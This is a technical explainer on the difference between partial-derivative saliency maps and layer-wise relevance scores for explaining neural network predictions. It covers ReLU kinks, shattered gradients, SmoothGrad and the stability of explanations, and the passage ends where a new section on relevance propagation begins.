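# Relevance versus partial derivatives for explaining neural network predictions

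## What does a partial derivative tell you about a prediction, and what does a relevance score tell you?

A neural network usually makes a prediction through too many numerical operations for a person to follow. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a single prediction by giving each part of the input a number. For an image, a heatmap shows these numbers as colours at the positions of the pixels. The number is commonly either a partial derivative, which measures how fast the network's output would change if one input changed slightly, or a relevance score, which is that input's share of the output. The two can rank the same inputs in opposite orders without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

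### The parts of a network

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, or neuron, and units stand in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, forms a weighted sum of them and applies a simple function to that sum. For unit $j$:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = f(z_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the value coming from unit $i$ in the previous layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The sum $z_j$ is unit $j$'s pre-activation, $f$ is its activation function, and its output $f(z_j)$ is its activation. In the first layer, the incoming values are the inputs $x_i$, such as the brightness of each pixel.

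A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$. It leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −0.5 and no bias has a pre-activation of 0.5, so a ReLU outputs 0.5. If the second weight is −1 instead, the pre-activation is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0.

The last layer gives one output score $S(x)$ for each class that the network can recognise, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but people who explain predictions often use the scores instead, because a class can gain probability merely through a fall in the scores of other classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they searched for images that a network would rate highly for a given class.

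### Scoring inputs by their derivatives

The partial derivative $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the slope of the score $S$ along the input $x_i$ when all other inputs stay fixed. If it equals 4, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04. The derivative's sign and size give the direction and strength of the effect. Backpropagation, which training already uses to compute derivatives from the output backwards, gives the derivative for every input in a single backward pass.

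Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single decision by the full set of these slopes, the gradient. They took the slopes of the probability that a classifier gives to a class. In one test, a classifier separated the iris species *versicolor* from two others in a standard data set of 150 flowers. That classifier outputs only labels and has no slope, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that. According to the explanations, a *setosa* flower fell outside *versicolor* because its petals were too small, and a *virginica* flower because its petals were too large. Each explanation is a direction in which the measurements would have to move for the label to change.

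For images, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign. A colour pixel has three inputs, one for each colour channel, and they scored the pixel by the largest absolute derivative among the three:

$$M_p = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right|$$

This is gradient saliency. The maximum is one norm, or measure of the length of a list of numbers, and other norms also work, such as the square root of the summed squares. A pixel has a high value if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a large image-recognition contest. The method had an error of 46.4% without any training on object positions, against 29.9% for the winning system, which did have such training. The maps therefore contain information about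 where an object is, but this result doesn't show which pixels led the network to its score.

Suppose a linear model scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, $S(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$. The derivative for pixel $p$ is its weight, $w_p$. Simonyan and colleagues used this case to motivate their method, and they took it as obvious that the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. But the weights are the same for every image, so every image gets the same importance map, even a completely black one. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes an alternative that credits each pixel with the term it adds to the sum, $w_p x_p$, which depends on the image as well as the model.

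### Sharing out the score

Gradient times input is the most direct way to extend that alternative to nonlinear networks. It multiplies the signed derivative by the input's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$, so an input of zero gets a score of zero, however steep the slope. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) studied the method and its link to relevance scores. Their follow-up paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), explains that the method is often preferred to the gradient alone because it uses the sign and strength of the input.

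Relevance starts from a requirement on the total. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, asked for scores $R_i$ that add up to the output:

$$\sum_i R_i = S(x)$$

A positive score counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. Under a requirement called conservation, the scores must add up to the same total in every layer, from the output back to the inputs. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current that flows into each junction also flows out of it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the family of rules that pass relevance backwards under this constraint.

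Because relevance scores are parts of one total, adding them makes sense. Summing over the three colour channels gives the relevance of a pixel, and summing over a region gives the relevance of the region. Montavon and colleagues mention a study that compared the total relevance inside the box around an object with that of the rest of the picture to measure how far a network relied on the background. Squared derivatives also have a total, but Montavon and colleagues point out that it is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the score is at that image, not how high it is.

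Conservation alone does not make a set of scores meaningful, and Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample. Suppose a linear score has two terms, +5 and −3, so the output is 2. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of the terms gives 1.25 and 0.75, while crediting each input with its own term gives 5 and −3. Both pairs add up to 2, but the proportional split gives a positive score to an input that lowered the output. Bach and colleagues rejected this split as unrealistic for many classification problems. Anyone who defends a relevance method therefore has to justify how it divides the total, as well as show that the scores add up to it.

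A contribution also needs a baseline, the reference input it is measured against, which is often all zeros. Bach and colleagues described their reference in terms of the output, as a score of zero, where a yes-or-no classifier is most uncertain. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a small network predicts low strength for a sample of concrete. The small amount of cement and the low age contribute to the low prediction, and the large amount of slag partly offsets them. The amounts of cement and slag are small or large only relative to some reference mix.

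Some explanation methods let the user choose the baseline, and others build it in. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) classify methods partly by this difference. They put gradient saliency under sensitivity, and LRP and gradient times input under attribution with an implicit baseline, because any baseline in these two is set by the method itself.

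### What would change the car, and what makes it a car

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used a picture of a car to contrast derivatives with relevance. They argued that partial derivatives only show what change would make the image belong more or less to the category. Strictly speaking, this does not explain the classifier's decision, because an explanation would show "what speaks for the presence of a car in the image".

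In a photograph of a car, a wheel may be clearly visible and a headlight half in shadow. The wheel may account for much of the "car" score while small changes to its pixels hardly matter, because the network already detects it fully. The headlight may contribute little as it is, but brightening it may raise the score steeply. A saliency map would then highlight the headlight and a relevance map the wheel. Samek and colleagues add that even a signed gradient gives only a direction in colour space for each pixel and does not indicate whether the region, as it stands, is evidence for or against the car.

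Montavon and colleagues call the question of what makes the image a car "more basic", and Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, call it "more fundamental". These writers overlap with the group that developed LRP. Which question matters more depends on what the user wants to do. Baehrens and colleagues had in mind chemists who start from a promising drug compound and must decide how to modify it. The derivative is useful to these chemists because they want to know which change would improve the compound. An auditor who wants to know whether a network recognised the car by the car itself or by the road beneath it needs the contributions.

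### An investment with two rankings

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, offer an example that needs no network at all. A model predicts the capital that a saver will have in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The saver puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, and the predicted capital is 115,000 dollars.

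| | Amount invested | Partial derivative | Contribution (zero baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment 1 | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| Investment 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, a slip, since its own total requires 10,000.)

Investment 2 is nearly ten times as important as investment 1 when measured by derivative, while investment 1 is more than ten times as important when measured by contribution. Both rankings are correct, but mistakes arise when someone uses one to answer a question that calls for the other. A saver deciding where to put another 1,000 dollars should use the derivatives, because the money would grow to 10,000 in investment 2 and to only 1,050 in investment 1. A saver who asks where the 115,000 will come from should use the contributions, which attribute about 91% of it to investment 1.

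The reversal comes entirely from multiplying each partial derivative by the amount invested, not from the complexity of neural networks, since the model is linear. In a linear model without a constant term, gradient times input gives exactly the values in the contribution column, which add up to the output.

The contribution column depends on the baseline. Suppose the saver had already committed 95,000 dollars to investment 1 and wants to explain only what the rest of the plan adds. From that baseline, investment 1 contributes 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 dollars and investment 2 still contributes 10,000, so the order flips again, while the derivatives stay at 1.05 and 10. Zero is only one possible baseline. It has a natural meaning for money, but for a pixel it may mean black, or average grey if the data are centred, and which of these stands for "nothing there" is a matter of judgement.

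### Removing an input to check an explanation

There is a more direct way to find out what an input does: take it away and run the model again. Leave-one-out scores each input by the resulting change in the output,

$$S(x) - S(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

and it needs no derivative and no access to the inside of the network. In the investment example it gives 105,000 and 10,000, the same as the contributions. Ancona and colleagues prove that this agreement between the methods they compare, gradient times input and one form of LRP among them, holds in general when the model behaves linearly.

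In nonlinear networks, the scores from removing inputs depend on how much is removed at a time. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Removal is also slow, because each input or patch requires its own run of the network. It can take hours for a single image, while derivatives and relevance need only one forward and one backward pass, or a few such passes.

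Removal matters here mainly as a way to test the other methods. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network's output depends on, which is different from looking reasonable. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favour explanations close to their expectations, and may rate a method lower even though it reflects the network more accurately. Higgs and colleagues make the same point about scientists, noting that an explanation can agree with everything an expert knows about the weather and still misdescribe the model.

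Ancona and colleagues compared leave-one-out with Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivatives along a path from the baseline to the actual input, on a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and its heatmap was less scattered. A person might well prefer this heatmap, since the hole is a good clue that the digit is a zero. The researchers then deleted pixels one by one, from the highest score down. The output changed faster at first under the leave-one-out ranking, but from about 20 pixels on, the Integrated Gradients ranking had the stronger effect. They take this to mean that leave-one-out captures the role of each pixel alone, while Integrated Gradients better captures the joint effect of many pixels.

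The result of a faithfulness test therefore also depends on what the explanation is supposed to measure. A correctly computed derivative is exactly faithful as a slope but can be a very poor measure of contribution. Deleting whole pixels is a large change, so a deletion test is closer to measuring contribution than the effect of small variations. If gradient saliency does poorly on such a test, this is partly because people are using it to measure contribution.

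### Where the two approaches came from

The derivative approach grew out of sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, worked out the first and second derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

The term "saliency map" had a different meaning in one of its early uses. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained networks on brain scans and defined the saliency of an input as the change in the network's training error after one removes that input and retrains. This is similar to leave-one-out, but applied to a whole data set rather than to one prediction. Each scan had 34,863 active points, too many to retrain for each one, so they used derivatives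 to approximate the effect of removal. The approximate maps looked almost identical to those they computed by actually removing inputs without retraining. The approximation worked well in that setting, where each of many thousands of inputs had only a tiny effect. Baehrens and colleagues later used the gradient to explain single decisions, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to large image networks.

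Relevance propagation has a shorter history. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and co-workers with an early version for hierarchical networks. In 2015, Bach and colleagues presented it as a general concept that applied to both neural networks and an older type of image classifier. That same year, Samek and colleagues, whose team shared members with Bach's, tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) against gradient saliency on three large image collections and judged LRP the better explanation.

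They also wrote that gradient saliency applies to networks "with differentiable units", meaning units whose activation function has a well-defined slope. LRP "does not use gradients" and therefore applies to networks in general, "including nets with non-continuous units", whose activation jumps from one value to another. Bach and colleagues had said much the same of their formula for distributing relevance. The formula divides relevance in proportion to the activations and weights that the network used for its prediction. It doesn't use the slope of the activation function, so a jump in that function does not stop the calculation.

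That argument concerns what one can compute. Elsewhere in their paper, Bach and colleagues describe the networks they set out to cover as having "arbitrary continuous neurons", a narrower class than the formula permits. Their two-term counterexample shows that a calculation can run without trouble, conserve the total exactly and still assign an input relevance of the wrong sign.

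## What must a network's units be like for gradients to explain it?

Samek and colleagues limited gradient saliency to networks with differentiable units, but they also describe passing the gradient through ReLUs, which have no derivative at zero. The condition therefore can't mean that every unit needs a derivative at every point. "Smooth and differentiable" covers four separate requirements, and a unit can meet some but not others.

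For gradients to explain a network's prediction, the derivative must exist at the input in question. It must also be non-zero over a substantial share of the possible inputs, because a slope that is zero almost everywhere cannot be used to rank one input above another. The derivative must be continuous, changing gradually as the input changes, so that two nearly identical images get nearly identical maps. The slope must also stay accurate over a large enough change in the input. A user who wants to know what happens when a region gets visibly darker needs a slope that holds for more than a thousandth of a grey level.

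Continuity does not guarantee reach. Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$. Its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, exists everywhere, is continuous and is almost never zero, but it swings between −9 and 11, going from one extreme to the other each time $x$ moves by about 0.003. At $x = 0$ the slope is 11, so a linear extrapolation gives a rise of 1.1 in the output when $x$ increases by 0.1, while the true rise is about 0.1.

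### Six common functions

The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Softplus is a rounded version of the ReLU,

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

where a higher $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. Max pooling, common in image networks, passes on only the largest value in a small patch. A step unit outputs 1 if its pre-activation is above zero and 0 otherwise, and rounding replaces a number by the nearest whole one.

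| Function | Derivative exists | Non-zero over a real share of inputs | Varies continuously | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Everywhere | Yes, though tiny far from zero | Yes | Short: the slope is 0.25 at $z=0$ and 0.018 at $z=4$ |
| Softplus | Everywhere | Yes | Yes | About $1/\beta$ near zero, long elsewhere |
| ReLU | Except at $z=0$ | Yes, for all $z>0$ | No, it jumps from 0 to 1 | Exact up to $z=0$ |
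| Max pooling | Except at ties | Yes, for the largest input | No, it jumps when another input becomes the largest | Exact until another input becomes the largest |
| Step | Except at the jump | No | Only trivially: it is 0 on both sides | Up to the jump, which it misses entirely |
| Rounding | Except halfway between whole numbers | No | Only trivially | Up to the next jump, less than 1 away |

The ReLU lacks a continuous derivative, but for a single unit its slope stays accurate over larger changes in input than the sigmoid's does. At a pre-activation of 5, the ReLU's slope of 1 gives the exact change in output for any decrease of up to 5. The sigmoid is saturated there, so its slope is nearly zero, even though its output would fall by about half if the pre-activation dropped to 0.

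A network may contain many thousands of ReLUs, and as the input changes, the slope of the output stays exact only until the first of them switches on or off. The slope can therefore be exact over only a very short distance for the whole network, even when each unit's own slope is exact over a long one.

### Why a ReLU network has a gradient in practice

The ReLU is continuous, but its slope jumps at zero, forming a kink. For a first-layer unit with two inputs, the kink lies along the line $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b = 0$. With more inputs, it lies along a plane or hyperplane. In either case it fills no volume, so an input chosen at random from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on it. Within each region between kinks, every ReLU stays either on or off, so a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is a linear function with a constant gradient there.

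Software still needs a value for the ReLU's slope at exactly zero. Any number from 0 to 1 is defensible, since each is the slope of a line that touches the ReLU at its kink without rising above it. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the widely used libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0. Mathematically the choice shouldn't matter, because backpropagation returns the true gradient for all but a negligible set of weights.

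Computer rounding, however, makes exact zeros more common. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and order of examples. One copy used a slope of 0 at the kink and the other used a slope of 1. The copies stayed identical for 64 steps, then diverged at step 65, when a pre-activation was exactly zero. The difference disappeared when numbers were stored in 64 bits instead of the usual 32.

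They also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network and checked whether the two choices ever gave different gradients on the digit data. The gradients differed for every set of weights in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40% of the sets in 32-bit arithmetic and for none in 64-bit arithmetic. These were gradients with respect to the weights, and a set counted as affected if they differed on even one batch of images. Such batches were rare, so the chance that the convention at zero alters any particular heatmap is much lower than 40%, though the experiment doesn't measure it.

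Exact zeros can occur even without rounding errors. If a patch of an image is completely black and black is stored as 0, every weighted input from that patch is zero, so a unit without a bias is exactly at its kink. The convention can even produce a wrong derivative for a function that has no kink. The expression $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at $x = 0$ software that uses a slope of 0 for both ReLUs returns 0. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) proves that such errors never happen for a class of networks with bias parameters, even though these networks can still have points without a derivative. In practice, then, the missing derivative at zero matters less than the ReLU's other problems.

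### Steps and tokens

A step unit has a more basic problem, which is that its derivative doesn't show whether the input is close to the threshold. Suppose an alarm goes off when the temperature $x$ is above 30 degrees, so $S(x)$ is 1 above 30 and 0 below. The derivative is 0 at 10, 30.1 and 80 degrees. Each zero is correct as a slope, since a small enough change in temperature doesn't affect the alarm. But a drop of 0.2 degrees would switch the alarm off at 30.1 degrees and change nothing at the other two temperatures.

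Backpropagation multiplies by the slope of every unit on the way back to the input. If every path through a network crosses a layer of step units, all inputs get a derivative of zero, even when every other layer is smooth. People who train such networks replace the zero with a made-up slope, called a surrogate gradient. Rounding has the same effect, because a rounded value always stays within 0.5 of the original but has a slope of zero wherever the slope exists.

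Gradients cannot be taken with respect to text directly, because text is discrete. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. If "good" is token 4,102 and "awful" is token 4,103, there is no token 4,102.5 and no small change along which to take a derivative. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding can vary continuously, so gradient methods take derivatives with respect to it.

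An embedding typically has hundreds or thousands of components, and a reader wants one score per token. One option is to take the length of the token's gradient, which measures sensitivity. Another is to multiply each component by its derivative and add up the products, which is gradient times input for the whole token.

Moving to embeddings solves the problem of existence but leaves the problem of reach. An embedding shifted by a tiny amount usually belongs to no token at all, so the small changes that the gradient describes are never real changes of text. The gradient does give an estimate for swapping token $a$ for token $b$,

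$$S(b) - S(a) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_a}$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. This is reliable only if the slope at $e_a$ holds all the way to $e_b$. Images do not need this detour. Even a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens, computes its embeddings from the pixel values by weighted sums, so the derivative can continue down to the pixels.

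### Two nearly identical inputs with opposite gradients

Max pooling over two values is the simplest function that shows what goes wrong without continuity:

$$y = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

The output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The inputs differ by 0.01 in each position, yet all the importance moves from the first position to the second.

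Both gradients are correct. At (1.00, 0.99), a tiny change to $x_2$ has no effect, because $x_1$ is larger. For bigger changes, the gradient is badly off. It predicts that lowering $x_1$ by 0.5 will lower the output by 0.5, but $x_2$ becomes the larger input and the output falls by only 0.01. It also predicts that raising $x_2$ by 0.5 will have no effect, but the output rises by 0.49.

A smooth maximum removes the jump. With a sharpness of 10 it is

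$$y = \frac{1}{10}\ln\left(e^{10x_1} + e^{10x_2}\right)$$

and its gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is about (0.52, 0.48). Swapping the inputs changes this only to (0.48, 0.52). The smooth version gives a more sensible account of two almost equal inputs, but it is a different function: its output at this point is about 1.06. A sharpness of 1,000 would bring the output back to 1.00, and the gradient would again be almost exactly (1, 0).

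Smoothness doesn't make the gradient accurate over a much larger range either. The gradient now predicts that lowering $x_1$ by 0.5 will lower the smooth output by about 0.26, but the true fall is about 0.07. The prediction is closer than before but still more than three times too large.

### The on/off factor

In a ReLU network, the same jumps occur at every unit. Backpropagation multiplies the signal at each ReLU by 1 if the unit's pre-activation is positive and by 0 if not. Samek and colleagues argued that this factor makes the backward pass discontinuous and "consequently strongly local". They expected gradient heatmaps to show mostly local features, such as details that would make a car look more or less like a car, and few of the global features that together make up the car. LRP does not multiply by this on/off factor, and they expected its heatmaps to favour global features.

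The discontinuity is real, but the argument uses "local" in two senses. A gradient is local because it describes small changes around one input, which is equally true in a sigmoid network, where the backward pass is continuous. A heatmap is local if it shows small details of the picture rather than whole objects. A jump in the gradient between images does not by itself determine which the heatmap shows. Samek and colleagues also passed relevance through max pooling to the location that had supplied the maximum, so in the two-input example relevance would jump from one input to the other just as the gradient does.

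### Shattered gradients

How often the gradient jumps depends on the network's depth. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using a network simple enough to plot its gradient. The network was untrained, with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

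With a single hidden layer, the plotted derivative looked like a random walk, in which each value is close to the one before. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The researchers call such gradients shattered.

They explain the effect by counting paths. The derivative of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output along which every unit is on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Suppose that for any one input half the units in each layer are on, and that for two different inputs a quarter are on for both. After $L$ layers, the fraction of paths that are on for one input is $(1/2)^L$, and the fraction on for both is $(1/4)^L$. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients comes only from the paths they share:

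$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. The assumption about halves and quarters held on average in their networks with batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals in each layer, but it does not hold for every pair of inputs.

This result depends heavily on the network's layout. Residual networks (resnets) add each block's input to its output, so part of the signal skips the block's units. Balduzzi and colleagues found that neighbouring gradients were still correlated in a 50-layer resnet, while those of a plain 50-layer network were indistinguishable from white noise. Their theory predicts that with batch normalisation, the correlation in a resnet with $L$ layers falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For 100 layers, the typical correlation is 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's addition is scaled down to a tenth.

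They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image. The networks had 2 to 50 layers. The similarity between the gradients of related images disappeared quickly with depth in the plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in the resnets.

Balduzzi and colleagues studied why deep networks are hard to train, not how to explain them. Their theory applies to random weights, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. So we can't conclude from $1/2^L$ that a trained network's saliency map is pure noise.

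Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give an example from a trained network. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with so little added noise that a person could not see the difference. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the three colour channels of one pixel changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The example covers a single pixel in a single photograph, so it does not show how common the problem is.

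### Curvature and manipulated maps

The gradient can change much more than this if someone chooses the noise to change it. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so that the network's output stayed nearly the same but the explanation became one they had chosen. In one case, an image of a dog got the heatmap of a cat, and in another, the heatmap spelled out a message that it had been manipulated.

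To do this, they defined a loss with two terms, the difference between the current map and the target map and the change in the network's output. They then adjusted the pixels step by step to reduce the loss. This requires differentiating the gradient, but the second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists, so they replaced the ReLUs with softplus units during the search and tested the finished images on the original network. They attacked six explanation methods on the image network VGG-16, using 100 randomly chosen images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

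Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way. For a network of softplus units, they prove a limit on this turn:

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $n(p)$ is the gradient at image $p$ scaled to length 1, $d(p, p_0)$ is the shortest distance between the two images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A ReLU is a softplus with infinite $\beta$, so the inequality sets no limit for ReLU networks. A low $\beta$ prevents the gradient from changing direction quickly, but the gradient may also change direction slowly when $\beta$ is high, because the inequality gives only an upper bound.

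Dombrowski and colleagues used the result as a defence. They kept the ReLU network for predictions but replaced its ReLUs with softplus units to compute explanations. With $\beta$ around 1, this roughly restored the manipulated images' original maps. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were also less effective.

The six methods they manipulated included LRP, with a rule that shares relevance in proportion to positive weighted inputs. That rule has no on/off factor for the ReLU, so omitting the factor is not enough to make a map stable. Their theorem covers only the gradient, and they leave extending it to propagation methods for future work. The search also finds the worst case, whereas ordinary camera noise would hardly ever give an image of a dog the heatmap of a cat.

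### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues proposed a remedy that leaves the network's units alone. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that increasing the number of copies beyond about 50 made little visible difference. On a random sample of 200 images, they judged the maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

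For a single ReLU, the slope is 1 in the noisy copies where the unit is on and 0 in the others, so SmoothGrad's average is the fraction of copies in which it is on. This fraction changes gradually as the image changes, whereas the slope itself jumps. In the example with two inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves $x_1$ larger in about 53% of draws, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.53, 0.47). Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU unit and noise of a suitable shape, the average is exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. In deeper networks the two kinds of smoothing give similar but not identical results. Softplus needs only one backward pass, compared with the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically needs.

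SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which can even out slopes that change too abruptly. It doesn't help with a step unit, because the derivative is zero for every copy that doesn't land exactly on the jump, so the average is zero too.

It is also unclear whether a tidier map is a better explanation. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct explanation to compare their maps with and judged them by eye. They acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, and that their method might sharpen the maps for a reason other than the one they proposed.

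### What smoothing changes

For a ReLU network, the average of the gradients over noisy copies of $x$ is the gradient of the network's mean output over those copies, not of its output at $x$ alone. Noise of 10% to 20% is visible, so the explanation partly describes how the network treats images other than $x$. Some of these images aren't valid, because noise can push a white pixel beyond the maximum brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples and puts their share as high as 12.62%.

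Softplus smoothing has the same drawback of changing the values that later layers receive. At a pre-activation of zero, a softplus unit with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69, while a ReLU outputs 0. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that the gradient maps came to resemble those of LRP and two related methods at low $\beta$.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure what smoothing changes. They defined the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed functions. Because the smoothed function is often unavailable, they approximated the gap by the change in the map's average spatial frequency, which is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones, and averaged over 1,000 images.

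| Network | Frequency, plain gradient | Frequency, SmoothGrad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, trained with softplus | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

(Values are in the paper's scaled units, and small mismatches come from rounding. The convolutional networks and the other two saw different image sets, so frequencies are comparable only within each pair.)

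The plain gradient of the network trained with softplus units was less grainy than the smoothed gradient of the ReLU network. Training with smooth units from the start ensures that the gradient comes from the same network that makes the predictions. This is only an option for someone who can still choose the units, and the smooth networks usually took longer to train.

A small change in frequency doesn't mean two maps agree, because equally grainy maps can highlight different pixels. The plain gradient also has a gap of zero by definition, because the gap measures only how closely a map matches the gradient, not how well it reflects each input's contribution.

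### Stability in recent networks

Much of the concern about kinks dates from a time when most image networks used ReLUs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions as the norm in modern designs. Two examples are GELU and SiLU, which resemble a ReLU with a rounded bend. Several of the networks it tests use one of these, while the older ResNet-101 uses ReLUs, so its gradient is constant within each linear region. But the paper's variant of Integrated Gradients improved stability as much on the ReLU networks as on the smooth ones.

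The activation function also seems to matter less than the overall design. When Mehrpanah and colleagues compared Vision Transformers with ReLU and GELU units, the transformer design did more than the choice of unit to make different explanation methods agree in frequency. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that, for the same reason, replacing ReLUs with smoother functions may bring little benefit in transformers that already use GELU.

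They focused on training instead. Their analysis links a higher learning rate, meaning larger weight adjustments at each training step, to lower curvature with respect to the input, which makes gradient maps harder to manipulate. In tests on a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, raising the learning rate barely slowed training, while penalising curvature directly made it about four times slower. The proof assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives, which a ReLU network does not strictly satisfy, so the evidence for such networks is experimental.

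*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also intervenes during training, by combining filters that smooth the network's internal signals with adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately perturbed images. The experiments cover convolutional networks and medium-sized image collections, and it is still unknown whether the approach works for transformers.

Shattering is still a standard explanation for unstable maps. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) cites it as a weakness of methods that propagate gradients or relevance scores. But the 2017 result is for plain ReLU networks with random weights, so it is weak evidence about networks with skip connections and smooth units. Stability has to be measured on each such network.

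In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) made such measurements for 13 explanation methods on eight image networks. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. Attention rollout, which traces how strongly a transformer's patches attend to one another from layer to layer, was one of the most stable methods, but its maps were poor at locating the object. High stability is easy to achieve without accuracy, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

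## How can relevance be passed back without derivatives?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance back using the network's weights and each unit's inputs and outputs during the prediction. These exist whether or not a unit has a derivative, so LRP doesn't need the derivatives that backpropagation multiplies together.

### One backward pass

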